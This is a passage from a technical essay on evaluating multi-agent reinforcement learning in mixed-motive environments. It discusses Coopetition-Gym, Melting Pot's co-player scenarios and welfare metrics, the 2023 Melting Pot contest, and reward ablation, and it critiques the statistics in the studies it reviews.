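Pant and Yu wrote the rubric, set the parameters and scored the results already knowing the history, so these percentages do not measure predictive accuracy. A stricter test would set the parameters using the first half of a relationship and then predict the second half. Pant and Yu also give no scores for the same environments with other parameters, so it is unclear how much the calibration improves the scores. A simulation in which trust grows and then collapses might match many rubric items for almost any failed partnership.

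Pant and Yu describe the case studies as "existence proofs", meaning that at some settings their equations produce events resembling one particular history. This is a reasonable claim, and the cases are realistic examples of unequal dependence, which many MARL benchmarks lack. However, the claim gives no reason to think that an algorithm with a high return in the Samsung–Sony environment would manage a real joint venture well.

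The timelines also match the real events only loosely. Each step in the Samsung–Sony environment represents a quarter of a year, so its 40 steps cover ten years, although the venture lasted about seven. The Renault–Nissan environment has 60 quarterly steps, which cover the 15 years from the alliance's start in 1999 to around 2014. But the last phase it is supposed to reproduce began with the arrest of the alliance's leader, Carlos Ghosn, in late 2018.

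## Choosing the other players and the measures

After choosing a mixed-motive environment, an evaluator has to choose the other players, because a policy's return can depend as much on its co-players as on the rules. Suppose three policies play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its co-player's previous move. The table gives each tested policy's return.

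| Tested policy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If the three co-players are equally common, the defector has the best average, 24.7, compared with 23 for tit-for-tat and 20 for the cooperator. If half the co-players play tit-for-tat and the rest are split evenly between cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat leads with 24.75 and the defector comes last with 22. The rules are the same in both cases, so a claim that one policy is better than another is incomplete unless the evaluator specifies the mix of co-players.

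Many papers test agents only with their training partners. If each policy in the table meets only copies of itself, the cooperator and tit-for-tat both score 30 and look equally good, even though the cooperator gets nothing from a defector.

### Partners from another training run

The easiest way to find unfamiliar partners is to repeat the training and swap agents between runs, as Gessler and colleagues did with their Overcooked teams. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this to define a measure called joint policy correlation. A table lists the returns of every pairing, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and pairs from separate runs in the other cells. If the diagonal averages 30 and the other cells average 20, agents lose a third of their reward when they change partners.

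On a small laser-tag map, independent learners lost 34.2% of their reward in this way, although every run used the same settings. A method that trains each policy against a mixture of others reduced the loss to 5.5%. Independent learners had no such loss in Gathering, the apple-collecting dilemma from 2017, or in a pathfinding game, presumably because neither requires much coordination.

A loss of zero does not show that agents can handle unfamiliar partners in general. If every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma produces defectors, every pairing yields the same poor return, so the loss is zero. Swapping agents between runs reveals incompatible conventions, but it only pairs agents with others trained the same way. Evaluators have to add free riders and reciprocators to test how the agents respond to them.

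### How Melting Pot builds a test

Melting Pot supplies such co-players. Leibo and colleagues call the physical world, with its map and rules, a substrate. The agents being tested are the focal population, and the players that the test supplies are the background population. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background players in the test and do not learn during it.

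Leibo and colleagues explain the design with a manufacturer of self-driving cars. The manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it needs to test for both. Melting Pot has three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background players. This tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal agents. This often tests whether a newcomer can recognise and follow local conventions.
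- In universalization mode, copies of a single focal policy fill every place. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players:

R̄ = (1/m) · Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

Here m is the number of focal players, Rᵢ is player i's return, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. The expectation E averages over the random draw of policies from the two populations and over chance events in the environment. Suppose five focal players in Clean Up earn 120, 100, 90, 40 and 0, while two free-riding background players earn 150 each. The score is 350 / 5 = 70, which excludes the background players' returns.

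Melting Pot draws each focal player at random from the trained population, so the same agent can fill several places. This penalizes a fixed division of labour. Suppose a researcher trains seven agents in Clean Up, and two become full-time cleaners while five only harvest. In a resident test with five focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁵, or about 19%. In universalization mode, there is a 71% chance that all seven players are harvesters, who will get few apples or none. Agents do better if each can do both jobs and choose based on what the others are doing.

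Most background players are trained agents. Designers often give them special rewards to produce a particular behaviour, such as specialising in rock, paper or scissors in a world based on that game. For conditional behaviour, they train an agent to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. One such player in Clean Up cleans only if others are cleaning. The designers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that do not behave as intended.

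The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists 22 scenarios from four worlds. They include the following background players:

| World | Background players | What they help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Free riders | Whether residents keep cleaning when some players never help |
| Clean Up | Reciprocators | Whether agents clean enough to bring others in |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Unconditional defectors | Whether agents can limit their losses |
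| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Players that defect forever after one, two or three defections against them | Whether agents avoid provoking lasting retaliation |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Unconditional cooperators | Whether agents exploit partners that never retaliate |
| Territory: Rooms | Aggressors | Whether agents can defend what they hold |

The score does not always reward the behaviour an evaluator hopes to see. Against unconditional cooperators, for example, agents maximise the focal per-capita return by defecting.

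A paper can also use Melting Pot's worlds without using its tests. *CoDreamer* (2024) describes experiments in four of the worlds, but it omits the test scenarios and gives every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. The results are evidence about learning to cooperate from images, but the agents never met players they hadn't trained with and had no conflicting interests.

### The 2021 experiment

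Leibo and colleagues' first experiment is still the main evidence on how the training reward affects how well agents perform with unfamiliar players. It covered 21 substrates, each with two to 16 players, and about 85 test scenarios. The researchers used three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer one with strong results on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for multi-agent settings.

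Each algorithm had two versions. In one, agents learned from their own rewards. In the other, which the paper calls "prosocial", they learned from the group's average reward. There was no prosocial version for zero-sum worlds, where the average is always zero. For a world with N players, the researchers trained N agents together, each for a billion steps.

Melting Pot converted the results into scores between 0 for the worst agent and 1 for the best. The agents on this scale included one that acted at random and the exploiters, which had trained directly on the test. V-MPO had the highest average, followed by OPRE and A3C, but its lead came from competitive worlds. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive ones. In Collaborative Cooking, Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, no agent did better than random, even with its training partners.

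Prosocial agents, which are trained on the collective reward, generally did worse in the tests than agents trained on their individual rewards. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE matched the individual-reward versions when playing with their training partners, but their scores fell closer to random when playing with strangers. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

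Each version of an algorithm had only one training run per world, so a difference in a single world could be due to chance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence because it covers many worlds and scenarios.

### Why the collective reward had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues say the prosocial agents did poorly in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky because they never had to deal with a defector during training. When all agents learn from the average reward, they all learn to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them in the test.

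Meeting some defectors in training might not be enough to solve this. If agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma are trained on the average of both players' payoffs, cooperation is the best response even to a defector. In a single round, an agent will therefore cooperate even if it recognises the defector, and its own payoff will be 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Melting Pot's score includes the 0 but not the defector's 5, so it tests the agent on its own payoff after training it to maximise the average.

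The prosocial agents did poorly in the Chemistry worlds even in training, so exploitation does not explain their results there. The laziness described earlier is a more likely cause.

In Clean Up, the same averaging solves a problem that individual learners could not. Suppose an agent's cleaning leads to seven more apples, all of which others pick. Its individual reward for cleaning is 0, but the average reward across seven players is 1. The agent learns to clean only from the averaged reward. Agents that learn from their own rewards may never clean the river enough for apples to grow, and they then do no better than random players.

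A prosocial group in Clean Up can lose apples to free riders, but if its agents keep the river clean, they may eat some of the apples themselves, which is better than having none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator that meets a defector ends up worse off than if it had defected too. This difference probably explains why unconditional cooperators lose less reward in Clean Up.

Doing better than random in Clean Up is easy, so success there does not show that the agents could resist exploitation. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation, which these agents did not learn from either training reward.

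### What Melting Pot 2.0 changed

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more than twice as many worlds and three training runs in each. They also added roles, so players in the same world can have different tastes or abilities. Two of the tests in Allelopathic Harvest show how much the background population can matter. In both, four visitors who prefer red berries join 12 residents, who plant red berries in one test and green in the other. Red berries are worth twice as much as green ones to the visitors, so a visitor who eats the same number of berries in both tests can earn twice as much when the residents plant red.

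A3C, renamed ACB, went from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from PopArt, which rescales an agent's value estimates so that large differences in reward do not disrupt learning. In 2021, V-MPO had PopArt and A3C did not, so the earlier ranking is weak evidence about the core algorithms.

The results for prosocial agents were more stable. They again did worse on average, and again only they were significantly better than random in Clean Up. But they were also best in several other worlds, including Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt in the Matrix and the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. The Stag Hunt result is hard to reconcile with 2021, when some prosocial agents did badly there. The algorithms, worlds and scenarios had all changed, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Training on the collective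 reward risks making agents exploitable, but the 2022 results do not support predicting this for every social dilemma.

Agapiou and colleagues also found that the normalised scores can be misleading. In Coins, players do better if each collects only coins of its own colour. Random players have a large negative return, whereas groups of defectors get about 0. If a random player scored −100 and the best agent 10, a defector at 0 would have a normalised score of 100/110, or 0.91. The actual scores in Coins looked high for this reason, although videos showed that none of the agents had learned to cooperate.

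The upper end of the scale can also fail. In one Clean Up test, the exploiter did no better than random. In one cooking test, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks. Evaluators should therefore report raw returns and the reference scores alongside normalised scores.

### The co-players' returns

Du and colleagues point out that choosing a measure is easy when every agent receives the same reward, because that reward is the only candidate. In mixed-motive environments, most researchers report the group's total or average return, but there is little agreement on how to measure cooperation itself. Many measures apply to only one environment, such as the amount of waste removed in Clean Up.

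The background per-capita return is a more general measure. It is the average return of the background players, so it shows how the focal agents affect them. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with half the co-players using tit-for-tat, the cooperator and the defector have nearly equal focal returns, 22.5 and 22. But their co-players earn an average of 35 with the cooperator and 7 with the defector.

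In the 2021 experiment, background players earned more on average with prosocial agents than with agents trained on individual rewards. The exceptions were Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work. The prosocial agents generally earned less themselves, so which version is preferable depends on whether the evaluator cares about the agents' owners or about everyone the agents meet.

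A higher background return is not always a good sign, because a defector's return also rises when it exploits other players. To interpret the return, an evaluator can compare it with the return the same background players get when a reference group replaces the focal agents. The evaluator should also report results separately for cooperative and exploitative background players.

### Equality

An average can hide a very unequal division. Leibo and colleagues measure equality among the background players with

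Q = 1 − [Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|] / [2m · Σᵢ rᵢ⁺],

where m is now the number of players being compared. rᵢ⁺ is player i's return, or 0 if that return is negative. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The same formula can be used for the focal agents or for the whole group.

Suppose four players have returns of (10, 10, 10, 10). All the differences are 0, so Q = 1. If the returns are (40, 0, 0, 0), the average is still 10. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the three pairs with a difference of 40 contribute 6 × 40 = 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and

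Q = 1 − 240/320 = 0.25.

Leibo and colleagues write that the value is 0 when only one player has a positive return, but their printed formula gives 1/m, which is 0.25 for four players and approaches 0 only in large groups. An evaluator who wants a scale from 0 to 1 can use (mQ − 1)/(m − 1) instead. Without this correction, the lowest possible score depends on group size, which matters when comparing worlds with different numbers of players.

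If k of the m players have the same positive return and the others have zero, Q is k/m. If two players in a Clean Up group do all the cleaning and never eat, while the other five harvest equally well, equality is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71. That may look respectable, even though the cleaners receive nothing for their work.

Equality is also uninformative without the returns. Groups with returns of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100, 100) both get a perfect score. If nobody has a positive return, as in a Clean Up group that never cleans, the formula divides by zero. The formula also replaces negative returns with 0, so (10, 0) and (10, −50) both score 0.5, which hides the second player's loss.

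In the 2021 experiment, prosocial agents usually did not reduce equality among the background players. The exception was Chicken in the Matrix, where they slightly increased inequality while greatly increasing the background players' average return. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some background players found a prosocial partner to exploit and others did not.

Du and colleagues describe another common measure, sustainability, which is the average time at which agents receive their rewards. In Commons Harvest, a group that strips the map early scores low. This measure is useful for shared resources but is of little use for a one-off bargain.

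### The gain from deviating

A group can have high and equal returns and still be fragile, because one member could do better by abandoning the arrangement. Agent i's deviation gain is

Gᵢ(π) = max Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π).

Here π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' fixed policies, and the maximum is over every policy π′ᵢ that agent i could adopt. If the deviation gain is zero for every agent, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain is 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, so a small gain shows that behaviour is stable but doesn't show that it is cooperative.

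In the solvable games of Pant and Yu, an evaluator can calculate this gain exactly. In the collective-action game with four agents described earlier, each agent earns about 205.0 if all contribute the maximum of 50. If one contributes nothing, the total contribution falls to 150, and the deviator earns (25/4) × 150^0.7, or about 208.5. It gains only 3.5, while each of the other three drops to about 158.5. Neither the average return nor the equality under full cooperation would show how small the deviator's gain is compared with the harm to the others.

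In a world such as Clean Up, nobody can check every possible policy, but an evaluator can freeze the other agents and train a new one to exploit them. The result is a lower bound on the gain from deviating, because a better learner might find a more profitable deviation. Some of Melting Pot's exploiters failed to beat random play after a billion steps, so this is a practical concern.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) describes such a test for groups of six agents, in which a defector is trained as the best response to a cooperative policy. It reports a ratio that is close to 1 when the defector can gain almost nothing. The ratio was between 1.8 and 2.2 for policies trained against a static adversary, and roughly 1.2 to 1.5 for policies trained against a defector that was also learning. In a harder test, a lone defector was the worst case, with ratios from 1.13 to 1.60. With two or more defectors,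 the ratio approached 1 because they left less cooperative surplus to take. An evaluator who tests only large groups of defectors could therefore miss the case where a defector gains the most.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 contest in which many teams submitted agents optimised for the focal per-capita return in four worlds: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix and Territory: Rooms. The final evaluation used 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes of each. Eight of the 23 teams that reached it beat the best published baseline.

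The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each world instead of learning, and its designers improved the rules by watching how they performed. The rules included ways for focal agents to recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, players are rewarded for claiming walls and can remove one another from the game. The winning agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that did not perform it as a background player. They then tried to get background players within range of their weapons.

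In Clean Up, the winning agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others became harvesters. Melting Pot draws focal agents at random to prevent a prearranged division of labour, but this routine let the agents assign roles after the test began. The cleaners also switched to harvesting if they saw enough other players in the water. In a scenario with reciprocators, focal agents lined up the same way, started cleaning to get a background player to join in, and then left it to clean while they ate.

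The focal agents often applied useful social skills, such as recognising allies and dividing up work, at the background players' expense. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns, especially those using hand-written rules, often left the background players with low returns. In one episode of Territory, two focal agents killed the only background player and shared its territory. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the ranking counted only the focal agents' returns.

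The held-out scenarios were also more familiar to participants than the term suggests. Participants had the code for 22 public scenarios of similar types, and they could then adjust their agents for ten days using scores from 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the final tests may have been too similar to the public scenarios and recommend more varied scenarios and several measures of social welfare.

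In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the best entries had won by cooperating. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with its social demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues modelled the expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one for each demand they kept. Factor j is the entry's ability θⱼ if the scenario has demand j, and a base rate ρ if it does not.

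The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they tended to do well in scenarios that did not make these demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. This fits the view that teams could win the contest without much cooperation, although a high base rate may also reflect general competence.

The estimates for individual abilities deserve less weight because some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues kept only demands that were associated with lower scores. Their base rate also differs from the chance of success without any demands, which is how they describe it. With seven factors, a base rate of 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The base rate is still a reasonable way to compare entries.

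### Co-players that respond

Later work has used varied co-players more, in training as well as testing. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they trained against a mixture of other learners and simple fixed policies, while agents trained only against one other learner ended up defecting.

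The process described in the paper has three steps. First, agents that meet many fixed policies learn to identify each one during an episode and play the best response. Second, this makes them vulnerable to extortion, because another agent can learn to behave so that their best response is to give it a larger share. Third, when two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A varied set of co-players can therefore change what agents learn, as well as reveal what they have failed to learn. But the evidence comes from a two-player game with two actions, and the process may not work as neatly in a world like Clean Up.

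Other researchers are using similar panels of co-players for language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tests agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment against fixed cooperators and defectors. The agents cooperated with the cooperators and with each other, but defected against the defectors. In a negotiation game, they also cooperated with agents trained on summed rewards and avoided exploitation by self-interested learners. The results cover eight training runs, but the trained agents were paired with each other only within the same run, so the results do not show whether agents from different runs would cooperate.

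*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent trained only on its own reward can sustain cooperation without being exploited, and how it can induce cooperation from a co-player that would normally defect. Evaluating this requires several kinds of co-player. A reciprocator can show whether the agent sustains cooperation, and an exploiter can show whether it protects itself. To test whether it can induce cooperation, we need a co-player that starts by defecting but can respond to incentives, either because it is still learning or because its fixed policy reacts to what others do. Melting Pot's "suspicious" reciprocators in Clean Up may come close to this. An unconditional defector would not work, because nothing the agent does will change its behaviour.

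## Changing the reward while keeping the rules fixed

Suppose a learning method wins 95% of its battles in SMAC but does badly in Clean Up. The conflict of interest between agents in Clean Up could explain the poor score, but so could differences between the two environments in actions, observations and how often agents receive rewards.

Reward ablation removes most of them. The evaluator trains the same method in the same environment several times, changing only the reward, and compares the results. Guo and colleagues did this in Clean Up, comparing individual and shared rewards. The agents with a shared reward did well, so the method could learn the task, and the agents with individual rewards must have failed for another reason.

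Changing the reward can also change how hard the task is to learn. If performance falls under a shared reward, the agents may have become lazy, even though their incentives to cooperate are stronger.

### Three rewards from the same payoffs

Coopetition-Gym makes reward ablation a standard option. At each step, the environment calculates a payoff πᵢ for every agent i, and Pant and Yu provide three ways to turn the payoffs into rewards:

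- **Private:** Rᵢ = πᵢ
- **Integrated:** Rᵢ = πᵢ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ + Mᵢ, where the sum covers every agent j other than i
- **Cooperative:** Rᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ πⱼ, where the sum covers all n agents

Dᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's payoff. At 0, agent i ignores j's payoff, and at 1 it values j's payoff as much as its own. Dᵢⱼ and Dⱼᵢ can differ. Coopetition-Gym's documentation describes how to calculate these weights from an agent's goals. Suppose a startup gives its revenue an importance of 0.8 and its brand 0.2. If it depends entirely on one platform for revenue and not at all for its brand, its weight on the platform's payoff is 0.8. The platform's weight on the startup's payoff might be 0.01, because the platform has thousands of other startups.

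Pant and Yu stress that D describes a relationship, not kindness. A supplier cares about its main customer's profits because it needs the customer to stay in business. This is a reasonable description of business partners, but it may count some effects twice, because a complete account of the supplier's payoff already includes any profit it loses when the customer does badly. Evaluators can more safely treat D as a setting that controls how far the agents' interests overlap.

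Mᵢ is a bonus or penalty for trust, loyalty or reciprocity, depending on the class of environment, and is zero in the interdependence class. In the other three classes, switching from private to integrated reward therefore changes two things at once.

### How large the weight has to be

An action that changes agent i's payoff by Δπᵢ and agent j's by Δπⱼ raises i's integrated reward when

Δπᵢ + Dᵢⱼ Δπⱼ > 0,

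leaving M aside. In the two-player public-goods game described earlier, contributing costs A 2 and gives B 8. A's reward therefore rises when −2 + 8D > 0, which means when D is greater than 0.25.

| A's training reward | Change in A's reward from contributing |
|---|---|
| Private | −2 |
| Integrated, D = 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Integrated, D = 0.25 | 0 |
| Integrated, D = 0.5 | +2 |
| Cooperative | +3 |

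If both players have a weight below 0.25, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 0.25, the dilemma disappears because each player does best by contributing, whatever the other does. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the label "integrated" whether the agents still have a conflict.

Unequal weights can leave one agent open to exploitation. Suppose A gives B's payoff a weight of 0.5, and B gives A's a weight of 0.1. A does best by contributing and B by withholding, so A's payoff is −2 and B's is 8. A's reward is −2 + 0.5 × 8 = 2, which looks like a success even though A loses 2 every time they play.

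The threshold also depends on the size of the group. If each of n players has the same weight on every other player, and each contribution is multiplied by m before the group divides it, contributing pays when

D > (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

With m = 1.6, as in the example, the threshold is 0.25 for two players, 0.5 for four and about 0.58 for ten. A weight of 0.4 would produce cooperation in a pair and free riding in a group of four.

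In other games, a very small weight is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In Pant and Yu's four-agent collective-action game, selfish agents contribute about 34 each out of a maximum of 50. When everyone contributes the maximum, the last unit from any agent costs it 1 and returns about 0.89 to each of the four. An agent that gives each other agent's reward a weight of D gains from contributing that unit if 0.89 + 3 × 0.89D is greater than 1, so D only has to exceed about 0.04. The suite's two-agent environments use weights such as 0.35 and 0.85. If the weights in the collective-action class are anywhere near those, the integrated reward leaves no free-rider problem.

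### The experiment

Pant and Yu's reference study ran all 16 learning algorithms in every environment under each of the three rewards, except that one algorithm cannot run with only two agents. They later extended it from seven random seeds to ten. They kept each algorithm's settings the same in every environment, so no algorithm benefited from being tuned for a particular one.

Seven of the algorithms are independent learners, and nine use CTDE. Pant and Yu asked which approach does better, and whether the answer depends on the reward. They compared the best independent learner with the best CTDE method:

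gap = (independent return − CTDE return) / CTDE return.

Their main example is the App Store environment, in which Apple, a leading developer and a small developer interact for 66 steps. Independent learning outperformed CTDE by 8.1% under private reward, where each agent kept its own payoff. It trailed CTDE by 1.7% under integrated reward and 3.5% under cooperative reward, both of which include other agents' payoffs.

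The leader changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 environments, but chance would produce about ten changes if the two approaches were equally good. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because the lead passed from independent learning to CTDE in nine of the 11 cases, as in the App Store. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least nine would favor CTDE only about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the environments as independent, though many share formulas and the same algorithms were used in all of them.

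Pant and Yu also averaged the returns under the integrated reward within each of their four environment classes. The best independent learner in every class was independent soft actor-critic (ISAC), an algorithm that encourages each agent to keep its choices varied while it learns. A positive gap means ISAC was ahead.

| Class | Best CTDE method | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
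| Interdependence | QMIX | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

The last interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show which approach is better for reciprocity. For the interdependence class, the returns Pant and Yu list give a gap of −5.9%, slightly larger than the −4.8% in their text, but the same approach leads in both cases.

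Some of the paper's text contradicts these results. One passage says CTDE leads under private reward, but the App Store chart shows the reverse. Another says independent learning does at least as well in the trust and reciprocity classes and CTDE leads in the other two, but the table shows independent learning leading in trust and collective action. The numbers here follow the tables and charts, which agree with each other on these points.

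Pant and Yu suggest that central critics struggle when agents' own actions keep changing their relationship, by building trust or loyalty, because the value the critic estimates keeps changing too. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. The boundaries between the classes are also uncertain. The Samsung–Sony environment is in the trust class and Renault–Nissan is in the interdependence class, but Pant and Yu's validation table swaps them.

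### One algorithm on each side

Each gap is between only two algorithms, so it may come from some difference other than central training. QMIX and COMA, the best CTDE methods in three of the four classes, choose from a fixed list of contribution levels, while ISAC can choose any level in the permitted range. A difference between ISAC and COMA could come from the critic, the available actions or many other details.

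Picking the best algorithm on each side also favours lucky results, and CTDE has nine chances to produce a high average while independent learning has seven. The other independent learners did much worse than ISAC, so its success is weak evidence about independent learning in general.

A fairer comparison pairs algorithms that share a learning rule. MASAC is the CTDE counterpart of ISAC, and MAPPO is the counterpart of IPPO. The table gives their average returns under integrated reward, along with those of random play. Pant and Yu list no figure for IPPO in the trust class.

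| Class | ISAC | MASAC (CTDE) | IPPO | MAPPO (CTDE) | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 65,364 | 39,733 | 13,489 | 37,480 | 17,595 |
| Trust | 65,496 | 54,771 | – | 28,990 | 32,418 |
| Collective action | 1,272,300 | 1,193,689 | 38,490 | 89,460 | 56,780 |
| Reciprocity | 122,285 | 85,620 | 31,450 | 62,120 | 42,680 |

ISAC beat MASAC in all four classes, and MAPPO beat IPPO in all three with figures. In these pairs, whether a central critic helps seems to depend on the learning rule, since the winner did not change with the class of environment. This undermines the claim that CTDE suits some classes and independent learning suits others.

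The paired algorithms also differ in implementation, since ISAC and IPPO use a standard software library while MASAC and MAPPO use the suite's own training code. IPPO did worse than random play in all three classes, which suggests that its settings were badly suited to these environments. MAPPO's better results are therefore weak evidence that central critics help.

One environment also dominates the collective-action average. ISAC's return was 5,539,736 in the Apache environment and between 90,548 and 424,560 in the other four, so Apache accounts for 87% of the total. A method could do better in the other four environments and still have a lower average for the class. Pant and Yu report that independent learning led in four of the five collective-action environments and that CTDE led in all five interdependence environments. Those counts are better evidence than the averages. An appendix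 also lists a higher return for MASAC than the main table does, and using that figure would reduce the collective-action gap from 11.8% to 6.6%.

More seeds might still change some of these results. In PlatformEcosystem, where one platform deals with several developers, four algorithms' average returns fell by 59% to 93% when Pant and Yu added the extra seeds. For two of the four, a statistical test indicated that the runs formed two groups, one with low returns and one with high. An average over seven of these runs depends heavily on how many land in each group.

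### Whether the environments need a central critic

A central critic can add most when the agents lack information, as in SMAC. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* lists 19 of the 20 environments as fully observable. In the other, the agents cannot observe how much value they can create by working together. A central critic therefore has less to add in Coopetition-Gym, and one would expect small gaps between the two approaches.

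The experiment also gives little indication of whether a central critic would help agents discover how to cooperate in a world like Clean Up, because each agent's only action is to set its level of cooperation. Pant and Yu tried adding a second action to the Samsung–Sony environment, which let each company take a larger share of the joint value. In most settings, IPPO stopped taking anything extra, while ISAC's behaviour varied with the rewards for taking more. Adding one action can therefore reveal differences that do not appear in the original version, but this test covered a single environment.

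Some algorithms rank differently here than in StarCraft. COMA was the weakest method in the equal battles of StarCraft+, but it was the best CTDE method in two of Pant and Yu's classes. MAPPO is strong in SMAC but did worse than random play in the trust class. These results don't establish that conflicting interests caused the reversals, because the actions, observations and training settings also differ.

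### Payoffs and rewards are different units

An evaluator needs a common measure to compare groups trained on different rewards. The obvious one is the payoff, which the game's rules determine in the same way for every group. If we assume both players learn their best responses under each setting, the public-goods example shows what can go wrong when the evaluator uses the training reward instead.

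| Training reward | What both players do | Payoff to each | Reward to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated, D = 0.5 | Contribute | 6 | 9 |
| Cooperative | Contribute | 6 | 6 |

The integrated setting looks 50% better than the cooperative one when measured by reward, but the players do the same thing in both, so their payoffs are identical.

Pant and Yu appear to have compared returns in reward units. They do not describe converting them to payoffs, and one of their measures makes little sense without a conversion. It is meant to show how much of an algorithm's return comes from the weights on partners' payoffs:

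share = (integrated return − private return) / integrated return.

Suppose two players contribute under both rewards, each with a payoff of 6. Their integrated reward is 9 if D is 0.5, so the share is (9 − 6)/9, or 33%, although changing the reward had no effect on their behaviour. More generally, if n agents receive equal payoffs and never change what they do, the share is

(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D).

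This is larger in bigger groups. Pant and Yu found the highest median share, 59.7%, in the collective-action class, where groups have four to six agents, and the lowest, 24.2%, in the trust class, where most environments have two agents. They report that the share in the collective-action class grows roughly as 1 − 1/n, which is what the formula gives when D is 1. Arithmetic alone could produce much of this pattern, so the pattern is poor evidence that the weights changed what the agents learned.

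For five of 287 combinations of algorithm and environment, all in the trust class, the return was lower under integrated reward than under private reward. The most extreme case was MAPPO in TrustDilemma. These exceptions are more informative than the other results because adding partners' payoffs should raise the return when those payoffs are positive, so a lower return suggests that behaviour became worse.

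The choice of units can even change which algorithm comes first. Suppose agent 1 puts a weight of 0.1 on agent 2's payoff, and agent 2 puts a weight of 0.9 on agent 1's. Two algorithms produce the following results:

| | Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 | Total payoff | Total integrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 10, 2 | 12 | 21.2 |
| Algorithm Y | 4, 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

Y leads by total payoff, but X leads by total integrated reward, because the integrated reward gives more weight to agent 1's payoff. The leader would change even if each algorithm learned the same policies under both rewards. This could explain some of the 11 changes of leader, especially where one agent depends much more on the other.

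Comparing private with cooperative reward avoids this problem. If every agent receives the average payoff, their rewards add up to the total payoff, just as private rewards do. The App Store change from +8.1% to −3.5% is therefore more trustworthy than the change to −1.7%, provided the published returns cover all three agents. Pant and Yu give no confidence intervals for these gaps, but they report that the pattern held in the extra seeds.

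QMIX poses a separate problem because it needs a single reward for the whole team, and Pant and Yu do not explain how they obtain one from private rewards. If they add the private rewards together, QMIX is trained on the total payoff, which is n times the cooperative reward. Switching from private to cooperative reward would then rescale QMIX's reward without changing its objective.

### Cooperation that the reward asks for

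Pant and Yu report that ISAC learned to keep contributing between 35% and 45% of the maximum in the collective-action environments. They call this "implicit cooperation" because a simple analysis predicts free riding. But that analysis is based only on private payoffs, whereas these agents were trained on the integrated reward, which also counts their partners' payoffs. If the weight on those payoffs is large enough, contributing increases an agent's own reward, so cooperation is unsurprising.

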